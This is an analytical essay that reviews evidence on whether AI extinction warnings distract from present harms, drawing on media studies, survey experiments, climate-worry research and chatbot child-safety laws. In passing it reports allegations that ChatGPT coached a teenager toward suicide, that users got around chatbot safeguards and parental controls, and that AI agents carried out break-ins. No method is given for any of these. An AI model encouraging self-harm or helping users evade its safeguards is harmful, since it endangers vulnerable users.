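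Journalists chose their verbs more carefully. In 33 of the 61 articles where the researchers could code the causal language, the main word was "alleged", and only five said that the chatbot "caused" the harm. The headlines were less restrained. The researchers judged 29 alarmist and 16 neutral. Only 18 articles gave details of a helpline or other crisis service. These numbers support Techdirt's complaint that coverage often reduces a death to a single explanation, although most reporters didn't state that explanation as fact.

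The review offers less evidence on the exploitation claim. Of the 60 articles with an entry on the subject, 51 included a call for regulation, which shows how readily these cases lead to arguments about policy. Chung and colleagues didn't record how many articles also warned about superintelligence or extinction, and their count doesn't distinguish calls for parental controls from calls to stop building more powerful models.

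The sample also covers only about four months. The researchers searched for articles from November 2022 onward but looked at only the first 100 Google News results for each search, and every article they kept dates from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The sample therefore leaves out the first reports of Pierre's death and of the Raines' lawsuit. The researchers describe those months as a period of intense media attention, but a search engine that favors recent news could produce the same pattern. And since nobody knows how many vulnerable people used chatbots without coming to harm, the review can't show how common such crises are.

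### Uncritical coverage or panic

Before these studies appeared, people who followed AI news disagreed about what was wrong with it. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, argued in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that the press mostly follows the industry. In 2018, researchers at the institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story.

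Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about technology and the media, thinks the greater problem is panic. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in spring 2023, she blamed the mass media for making "AI doomerism" mainstream. Her later Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, cites examples including a June 2023 TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". As evidence that such stories attract readers, she cites a Guardian journalist who said his article on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as his article on the best. In her view, reporters rarely explain that many of the warnings come from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalists around LessWrong, or who pays for them.

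Both accounts describe the news up to about 2024, and both are weaker than they look. Most of Nielsen's evidence predates ChatGPT, as he points out. Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mainly a list of striking headlines, and two of the most striking, from the New York Times and TIME, ran above guest essays by people who wanted to raise the alarm. Such essays show what editors were willing to print, but little about how reporters covered AI.

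Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt seem to rely on the same study of British headlines from early 2023. Nielsen reports that the headlines swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. Weiss-Blatt reports that only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a headline that isn't positive could be about students cheating on essays rather than extinction.

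The two accounts can also be combined. Altman, for example, both promised wonders and warned of "lights out for all of us". A reporter who takes executives at their word will pass on both kinds of claim, which is close to what critics mean when they accuse the industry of criti-hype. If so, the remedy is for reporters to question executives harder about both.

Studies of individual newspapers are more favorable to journalists. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found less hype than they had expected, and a common assumption that AI's advance was inevitable even though nobody knew where it would lead. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that the tone was cautious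 and that everyday uses and current effects got more attention than speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. That last finding supports Nielsen's worry about sources, but the studies don't support his general picture of an uncritical press.

Counts of coverage from 2025 show less sign of panic:

- Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports on 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, which researchers coded by hand. They rated 47% as positive. Articles about companies adopting a tool are likely to be cheerful, so this can't stand for AI news in general.
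- Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, had 4%. Among AI leaders, Altman had 33% of the coverage and Dario Amodei 4%. Carma sells media monitoring, and these are shares of attention, so they don't show whether the articles were critical.

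Weiss-Blatt had also written that the mood had shifted over the previous year from treating AI as a threat to treating it as an opportunity.

By September 2026 coverage had shifted back. A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news site and cable show had run the story of doom. Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of falsely telling the public for weeks that software had become aware and was about to kill everybody. Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that the coverage left readers without enough answers.

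These are the impressions of people who were already annoyed, and no count of that month's coverage seems to have been published yet. They are probably right that there was far more talk of extinction than before. Counts that end in 2024 or 2025 can't be used to refute them, because they stop before that month.

The claim that the press had stopped asking questions is more doubtful, since these critics were writing in the press. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's mid-September digest of foreign coverage, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* ("Huge teams with giant budgets are working to destroy humanity"), quotes a writer in The Times of London who saw plain self-interest in technology executives' warnings. A writer in Der Spiegel admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed such warnings as publicity through fear, but the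 break-ins by AI agents had changed his mind. An editor chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but they show that the suspicion behind the word "criti-hype" had reached large newspapers.

### Searches, followers and grants

News articles show what editors chose to publish. At the end of 2023, an analyst working in AI governance looked at other evidence on whether existential risk was distracting from present harms: government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of well-known critics, and grants to organizations concerned with present harms. The analyst also considered environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, but didn't find the comparison decisive. Overall, the evidence gave some reason to think that existential risk had not taken attention or resources from present harms so far.

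The analyst disclosed being closer to the people who worry about existential risk, who would like this to be true. Someone else might have chosen different indicators. But the analyst also published the results that contradicted it, and they are worth a close look.

The search analysis used Google data from January 2022 onward. General interest in AI affects searches for both extinction and algorithmic bias, so the two tend to rise together even if neither affects the other. The analyst used a statistical model to remove this shared influence and estimated how searches for 14 topics changed when searches about existential risk rose. The topics included harms, critics such as Emily Bender, and organizations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

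For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" fell. All four effects were modest. Searches for "copyright" fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the drop from a reading higher than 62% of the others to one in the middle.

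Those four results are a problem for the analyst's conclusion, because the increases were in searches for a critic and a campaign group, while the decreases were in searches for topics. Reporters who cover a dramatic warning often call a critic for a response, which makes the critic better known without necessarily telling anyone more about the harm she studies. The analyst also found that several critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the 2023 warnings, and the same explanation may apply. Four results are too few to make this more than a suggestion. "Copyright" is a very broad search term, and the model would be wrong if something it left out, such as a congressional hearing on AI, affected both kinds of search.

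Searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before it. This is consistent with the model's estimate that they would have risen further without the interest in extinction.

The figures on grants look more encouraging. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

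These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so any loss of interest might not have shown up until 2024 or later, after the figures end. The recipients were also among the best-known organizations in the field, and smaller groups without famous founders may have had a harder time raising money.

A better reason to doubt that the two causes compete for donations is that the main donors to work on existential risk would probably otherwise have given to other causes they already favored, rather than to campaigns against biased algorithms. Freethink names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements concerned with extinction, and reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Funding for one cause is more likely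 to displace funding for the other when a single institution decides between them, as a government research agency might.

### What governments put on the agenda

Attention from governments is scarcer than money from donors, because a summit lasts only a day or two. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that prominent international initiatives have concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, creating a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on governing AI.

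The British summit fits their description. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable way to plan one meeting, since an AI that escaped human control would threaten every country. But if the organizers of every major meeting reason this way, ministers will keep leaving discrimination for others to address.

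Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 research papers, almost all from before the autumn of 2023, and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, but they didn't count agendas. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers were studying present harms, but the claim that governments overlooked those harms rests on the two examples. To show whether the warnings of 2023 led governments to change their priorities, someone would have to compare many agendas from before and after the warnings.

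Later summits dropped "safety" from their names. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi a year later was the AI Impact Summit. Names alone don't show what was on the agenda, but these don't suggest that fear of extinction had a lasting influence on the summits.

National policy gives less support to the idea of a visibility gap. President Biden's executive order, issued only days before the British summit, also dealt with present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills are evidence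 of interest rather than results.

President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, removing both its protections against present harms and its provisions on catastrophic risk. His opposition to regulating AI was a much bigger problem for supporters of either kind of rule than they were for each other.

### Why a rise in both subjects proves little

Much of the evidence against distraction shows only that attention to present harms increased along with talk of extinction. This doesn't rule out distraction, because ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Ruling it out would require an estimate of how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

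A newspaper's archive can't show whether warnings about extinction from AI increased or reduced its coverage of biased algorithms, because it doesn't show how many articles the newspaper would have published without the warnings. In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 100 articles on biased algorithms in the year before the warnings and 150 in the year after. If excitement over ChatGPT alone would have led it to publish 180, the warnings reduced coverage by 30 articles, even though the total still grew by half. If it would otherwise have published only 120, the warnings added 30.

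People who believe that warnings of extinction distract from harms such as discrimination face the same problem. A month full of apocalyptic headlines doesn't prove their case, because the stories that editors dropped to make room may have had nothing to do with AI. The media researcher Felix Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2%. With that much room for AI, a newspaper can cover extinction and discrimination in the same week. Simon's figures can't show what lost out, because they too lack a comparison with what outlets would have covered if AI had got less attention.

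Better evidence would come from sudden events that had little to do with how much editors cared about present harms. Coxon's resignation is a good candidate. A researcher could compare newspapers that covered it heavily with similar ones that mostly ignored it, counting each group's articles on discrimination, fraud and chatbot safety in the weeks before and after. If those articles became scarcer only at the newspapers that covered Coxon heavily, that would be evidence of distraction. If they became more common there, it would suggest that one worry about AI draws attention to the others. Editors who gave Coxon a lot of space may differ in other ways, but the comparison would still test the claim much better than a total for the whole year.

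## What experiments on the public show

Unlike a newspaper's archive, an experiment can compare people who read about extinction with people who don't. Researchers assign the reading at random, then ask everyone about AI's other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this with 10,800 people. Their results mostly support the title's claim about individual readers, although one suggests otherwise.

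### How the experiments worked

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online surveys in 2024 through Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions in advance so that they couldn't choose new ones to suit the results.

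Each survey had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the prose would be similar across groups.

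Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

In one comparison from June, people who had read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe an average of 0.25 points higher, on a scale up to 5, than people in the control group. Some participants were surely more anxious than others, or knew more about AI, but random assignment spreads such people about evenly across the groups, so the headlines are the most likely reason for the difference.

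The researchers also test for distraction by comparing how the same two groups rate present harms. If fear of extinction pushes out other worries, people who have just read about extinction should rate bias and job losses lower than the control group does.

### What happened to concern about present harms

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

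| Rating of present harms | Survey | Scale | Change in points | Approximate 95% range | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.0 to 0.7 | 0.37 |
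| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Among 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass that test by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward. Their article gives no ranges for the effects, so those in the table are rough calculations from the unadjusted P values. For the two P values that the article rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest possible range.

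Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in February remains clear after the adjustment. That result is the opposite of distraction, because people who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could also cause present harms.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, equivalent to about four people in ten each lowering their rating by one point. We would expect such a drop if the distraction claim were true, and it missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance by only 0.001. Simple contrast could explain it, since a biased hiring program may look like a smaller problem next to the end of humanity, even to a reader who has just become more suspicious of AI.

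But the drop didn't reappear in June, when Hoes and Gilardi put the same question to a larger sample. The June range rules out a fall of much more than 0.2 points, and the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, which may have mattered. Participants in May also rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas those in June rated all of them. The June result deserves more weight, but the two together are consistent with a small drop.

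The phrase "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. Hoes's wording is better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" to mean that everyone would die. Some may have been reporting how seriously they took each danger rather than how much damage it would do.

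Hoes doesn't seem to have been trying to help AI safety advocates. When she announced the results on social media, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls that phrase obnoxious but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against the finding.

### What five headlines can't test

Critics of extinction coverage usually complain that it displaces other coverage. A reader who gets five stories about extinction may miss five about discrimination. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms would address that complaint more closely than comparing it with the control group, which read no headlines.

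Participants also read only five headlines before answering a survey, whereas real readers may see such warnings for weeks. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or weaken it if readers get bored. The surveys took place before Megan Garcia and the Raines sued, when chatbot-linked deaths were much less familiar.

A person can rate their concern about discrimination at 8 out of 10 without ever writing to a legislator about it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some questions closer to action, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, whether they supported policies to govern AI. The main text of their article doesn't give those results, but they have put their data online, so other researchers can check whether the extinction headlines changed what people were willing to sign or support.

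The most important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals rather than institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review research on why people treat AI as human-like, and what follows from it, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They conclude that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For example, a newspaper editor could remain just as worried about biased algorithms and still give the front page to warnings that AI could end the world.

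### Worry and attention

Psychologists had already met this problem in research on climate change. Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when a new threat alarms them, they worry less about older ones. Concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States with the recession of 2008, which seemed to fit her idea. The pandemic was a much larger test, because it frightened nearly everyone at once and had no obvious connection with carbon emissions.

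Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, answers hardly changed. On the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

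Public discussion changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues found that US Facebook users' sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

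*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people's attention may be finite, but found limited evidence that their worry is.

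Hoes and Gilardi asked people directly about AI's present harms, which brought those harms to everyone's attention, and then measured concern. A British survey about climate change in June 2020 would have found plenty of concern too, even though people had largely stopped tweeting about it. So the Zurich results are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, but they provide little evidence about attention, which editors and legislators have to ration.

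*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, a 2020 conference poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, reports early results from 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. A new threat may draw attention to problems people connect with it and away from those they don't.

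News stories about extinction and about biased algorithms both concern AI, and often the same companies, so in that respect the two topics resemble COVID-19 and unemployment more than COVID-19 and climate change. The comparison is loose, though, because the pandemic put people out of work, and a reporter covering it had to write about jobs. A reporter can cover Coxon's resignation without mentioning discrimination.

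Studies of the war in Ukraine found a similar pattern for worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. This doesn't prove that one worry causes another, because people were surveyed only once and an anxious person may give high answers to both questions. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a conference paper, followed opinion over time and found that fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 European Union countries between January and autumn 2022. Other events that year, including the weather,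 could also explain the rise.

But steady worry doesn't guarantee steady support for a policy. In a European experiment described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, people who read a message about climate change that also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read about climate change alone. A German experiment found that the war in Ukraine didn't reduce willingness to support climate action. The European result is the best sign in this research that distraction could affect law through public opinion, although the threats in that experiment were largely unrelated.

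### Whether warnings build support for regulation

Even if talk of extinction distracts few people, it might still fail to persuade many. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it does fail to persuade. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand laws against AI's dangers, so they are criticizing their own side's message.

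An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

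This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them changes minds, because every group saw messages and nobody gave an opinion on regulation both before and after reading them. One message would rank last even if all 18 increased support for regulation. A campaigner could use the result to decide which leaflet to print first, but not to predict whether a leaflet about extinction would raise support, lower it or have no effect.

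Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why existential risk did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the message test doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also mention an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved the American public by depicting nuclear war. They answer that viewers could draw on memories of Hiroshima and bombed European cities, while an AI takeover has no such precedent.

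People can also worry about something without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where two of these researchers work, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. If that holds for voters in general, people who report high concern in an online experiment may put very little pressure on legislators to pass any kind of law.

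### Individual cases and statistics

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss deaths linked to chatbots, which bears on the exploitation claim. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about AI and suicide filled the news in late August 2025, the month the Raines sued. In focus groups, people discussing children's safety kept bringing up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer.

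A rise in searches shows that the story caught people's attention, but not that a single case persuades better than a statistic would. Testing that would mean having some people read about Adam and others read about how often chatbots mishandle suicidal users, and neither this research nor Hoes and Gilardi's made that comparison. In the message test, a line written as a personal story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. One clumsy sentence can't establish whether vividness works, but the researchers concluded that concrete risks to jobs and children did better than vivid storytelling.

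Their advice to campaigners is uncomfortable to read. They acknowledge that a case like Adam's leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, yet they recommend stories of present-day harm as a way to raise AI's political importance "regardless of how common they may be". They write that a child's death after conversations with an AI strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They hope the public will demand structural laws meant to reduce AI's risks in general, and their paper opens with the risks of catastrophe and extinction.

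This is close to what accusers mean by exploitation, and it comes from people who share the larger fear. Adam's case would support a campaign for safer chatbots, but even that campaign would fail the test of accuracy if it relied on an impression that the campaigners knew was exaggerated.

However, the strategy fits badly with the distraction claim. Trippenbach and colleagues want people who fear extinction to talk less about it and more about jobs and children. If campaigners took this advice, they would give more attention to present harms, though perhaps not for the reasons critics such as Emily Bender would like.

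### Telling people what the warner stands to gain

When critics point out that the person giving a warning profits, they presumably hope listeners will trust the warning less. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested this. Their experiments varied the subjects or themes participants saw, but did not compare people who were told that the person giving a warning owned shares in an AI company with people who received the same warning without that fact.

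Many people may already assume that AI companies look after themselves, so hearing that a chief executive owns stock in the company might surprise fewer people than accusers expect. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% of respondents said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind when they build their models, while 33% said they do.

Lower trust in a warning also needn't reduce support for regulation. A voter who decides that a company has been frightening people to attract investors may stop believing that AI could cause extinction, yet conclude that the company needs oversight. Another may decide that the whole subject is a sales pitch and lose interest in regulating it. An experiment would therefore have to measure belief in the danger, trust in the speaker and support for specific rules separately, because the same accusation could lower one and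 raise another.

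## Laws that followed chatbot-linked deaths

By early December 2026, California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots, and Congress was still arguing over several bills. Canada had a bill in committee, ten months after a mass shooting by someone who had used ChatGPT. Campaigners and politicians cited particular deaths to support most of these measures, so it is fair to ask whether each would have helped the people who died.

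### The parents' testimony

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it American lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. The parents were Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother who appeared as Jane Doe. The other two witnesses came from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology.

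Bloomberg Law's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) quotes Raine's reason for coming: "by speaking out we can prevent the same suffering for families across the country." The senators were therefore not using Adam's death against his parents' wishes. In his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) said that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son towards suicide. His lawsuit makes the same allegation, which OpenAI denies.

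Senators then sent Raine further questions. In his answers (*Questions for the Record*, Raine, 2025), he asked above all for openness and said OpenAI shouldn't be able to use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children. He also cited a Washington Post columnist who bypassed ChatGPT's new parental controls within minutes.

### California's first law

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, was proposed before Adam died. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) dates the proposal to 30 January 2025 and the enactment to 13 October. Sewell Setzer's earlier death prompted the bill. Adam's death came too late to do so, though the publicity may have helped the bill pass.

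The law puts these duties on companies that offer companion chatbots:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and warn that it may not suit minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.
- They must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.
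- They must remind minors that they are talking to AI and keep sexual content away from them, as a California State Senate press release explains.
- They must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

Anyone injured because a company broke these rules can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

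An earlier version of SB 243 also required regular audits by outsiders. Late amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted video games and smart speakers, and some supporters then withdrew, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators took more than eight months over the bill and weakened it, whereas people who object to laws passed after tragedies usually fear that legislators will rush and go too far.

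The California law might not have protected Sewell directly, because he lived in Florida. A similar law in Florida would have covered Character.AI, and the rule on sexual content is relevant to the relationship his mother describes. The notices would probably have helped less, since people can become attached to software even when they know it is software.

Adam lived in California, but he used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thinks SB 243 may cover some chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use. Even if it covers ChatGPT, the protocol it requires might have changed little. ChatGPT already had protections, which Adam reportedly got around. OpenAI's systems had also identified hundreds of his messages as self-harm content, but SB 243 doesn't require companies to tell parents about such messages. The law would mainly have helped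 the Raines by giving them another ground for suing.

Nobody yet has good evidence of how well these duties work, because companies don't have to file their first reports until July 2027. Those reports will include the number of times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. A higher count could mean that chatbots got better at noticing distress, that more distressed people used them, or that companies began sending hotline details to anyone who sounded sad. To learn whether the law saves lives, researchers would also need to know what happened to those users afterwards.

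### Stricter state laws and stalled federal bills

California brought back outside audits in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and have their compliance independently audited, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Such an audit might have examined what OpenAI did with the warnings its own systems produced, which is the most important question in Adam's case.

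New York had required suicide protocols and reminders every three hours since November 2025. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, which takes effect in January. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists some of the twelve kinds of chatbot behavior the law bans with minors. A chatbot may not claim to be human or to have a personal relationship with a child, flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or discourage the child from seeking help. It may not use what a child said about their mental health in an earlier session.

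New York's law comes closest to addressing the design choices that the families' lawyers blame. Its definition of a companion also seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. If both boys had lived in New York under this law, their parents could have cited specific chatbot messages and asked the attorney general to sue.

However, New York's rule about memory could backfire. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks it whether her parents will be out that evening, the chatbot can recognize the danger in the second question only by using the first conversation. Read literally, the law forbids that. It also doesn't define "flattery," and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that she wasn't sure where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. Hochul signed the bill in the last days of her re-election campaign. Of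 these laws, New York's gives the most support to people who distrust legislation inspired by tragedies.

Congress has done less. The GUARD Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office. If age checks worked, the ban would have kept Sewell off Character.AI. Civil liberties groups consider the wording too broad, The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

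In June, two other senators introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a general framework for chatbots and child safety, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July bill that would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

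The main obstacle has been a disagreement over how much to demand of online platforms in general. In June the House voted 266 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety rules that requires platforms to have reasonable policies against certain harms to minors. The Senate's rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, goes further and imposes a duty of care, which requires platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent those harms. Its sponsors refuse to give up the duty. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill because he thought the duty would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

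Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, found that one child-safety measure had a chance of passing before the session ends because senators had attached it to the annual defense bill. The measure has little to do with suicide. It would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms that promoted or facilitated the abuse. Hawley also introduced a bill in November to stop companies from forcing families of children harmed online into private arbitration. Matthew Raine had complained about that kind of fine print. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told senators that a right to sue "that ends in secret arbitration is a right in name only."

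Any bill that hasn't passed by January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says states may move faster.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". It didn't tell the police because it judged that the threat wasn't "imminent", which was its own standard for reporting. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police. The day after the shooting, OpenAI met the provincial government about opening a Canadian office and didn't mention the account, according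 to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

No law had required OpenAI to call the police, though Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information if it believes there is a risk of significant harm. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa and demanded stronger safeguards and clearer ways of reporting credible threats. He said he was not ruling out any option.

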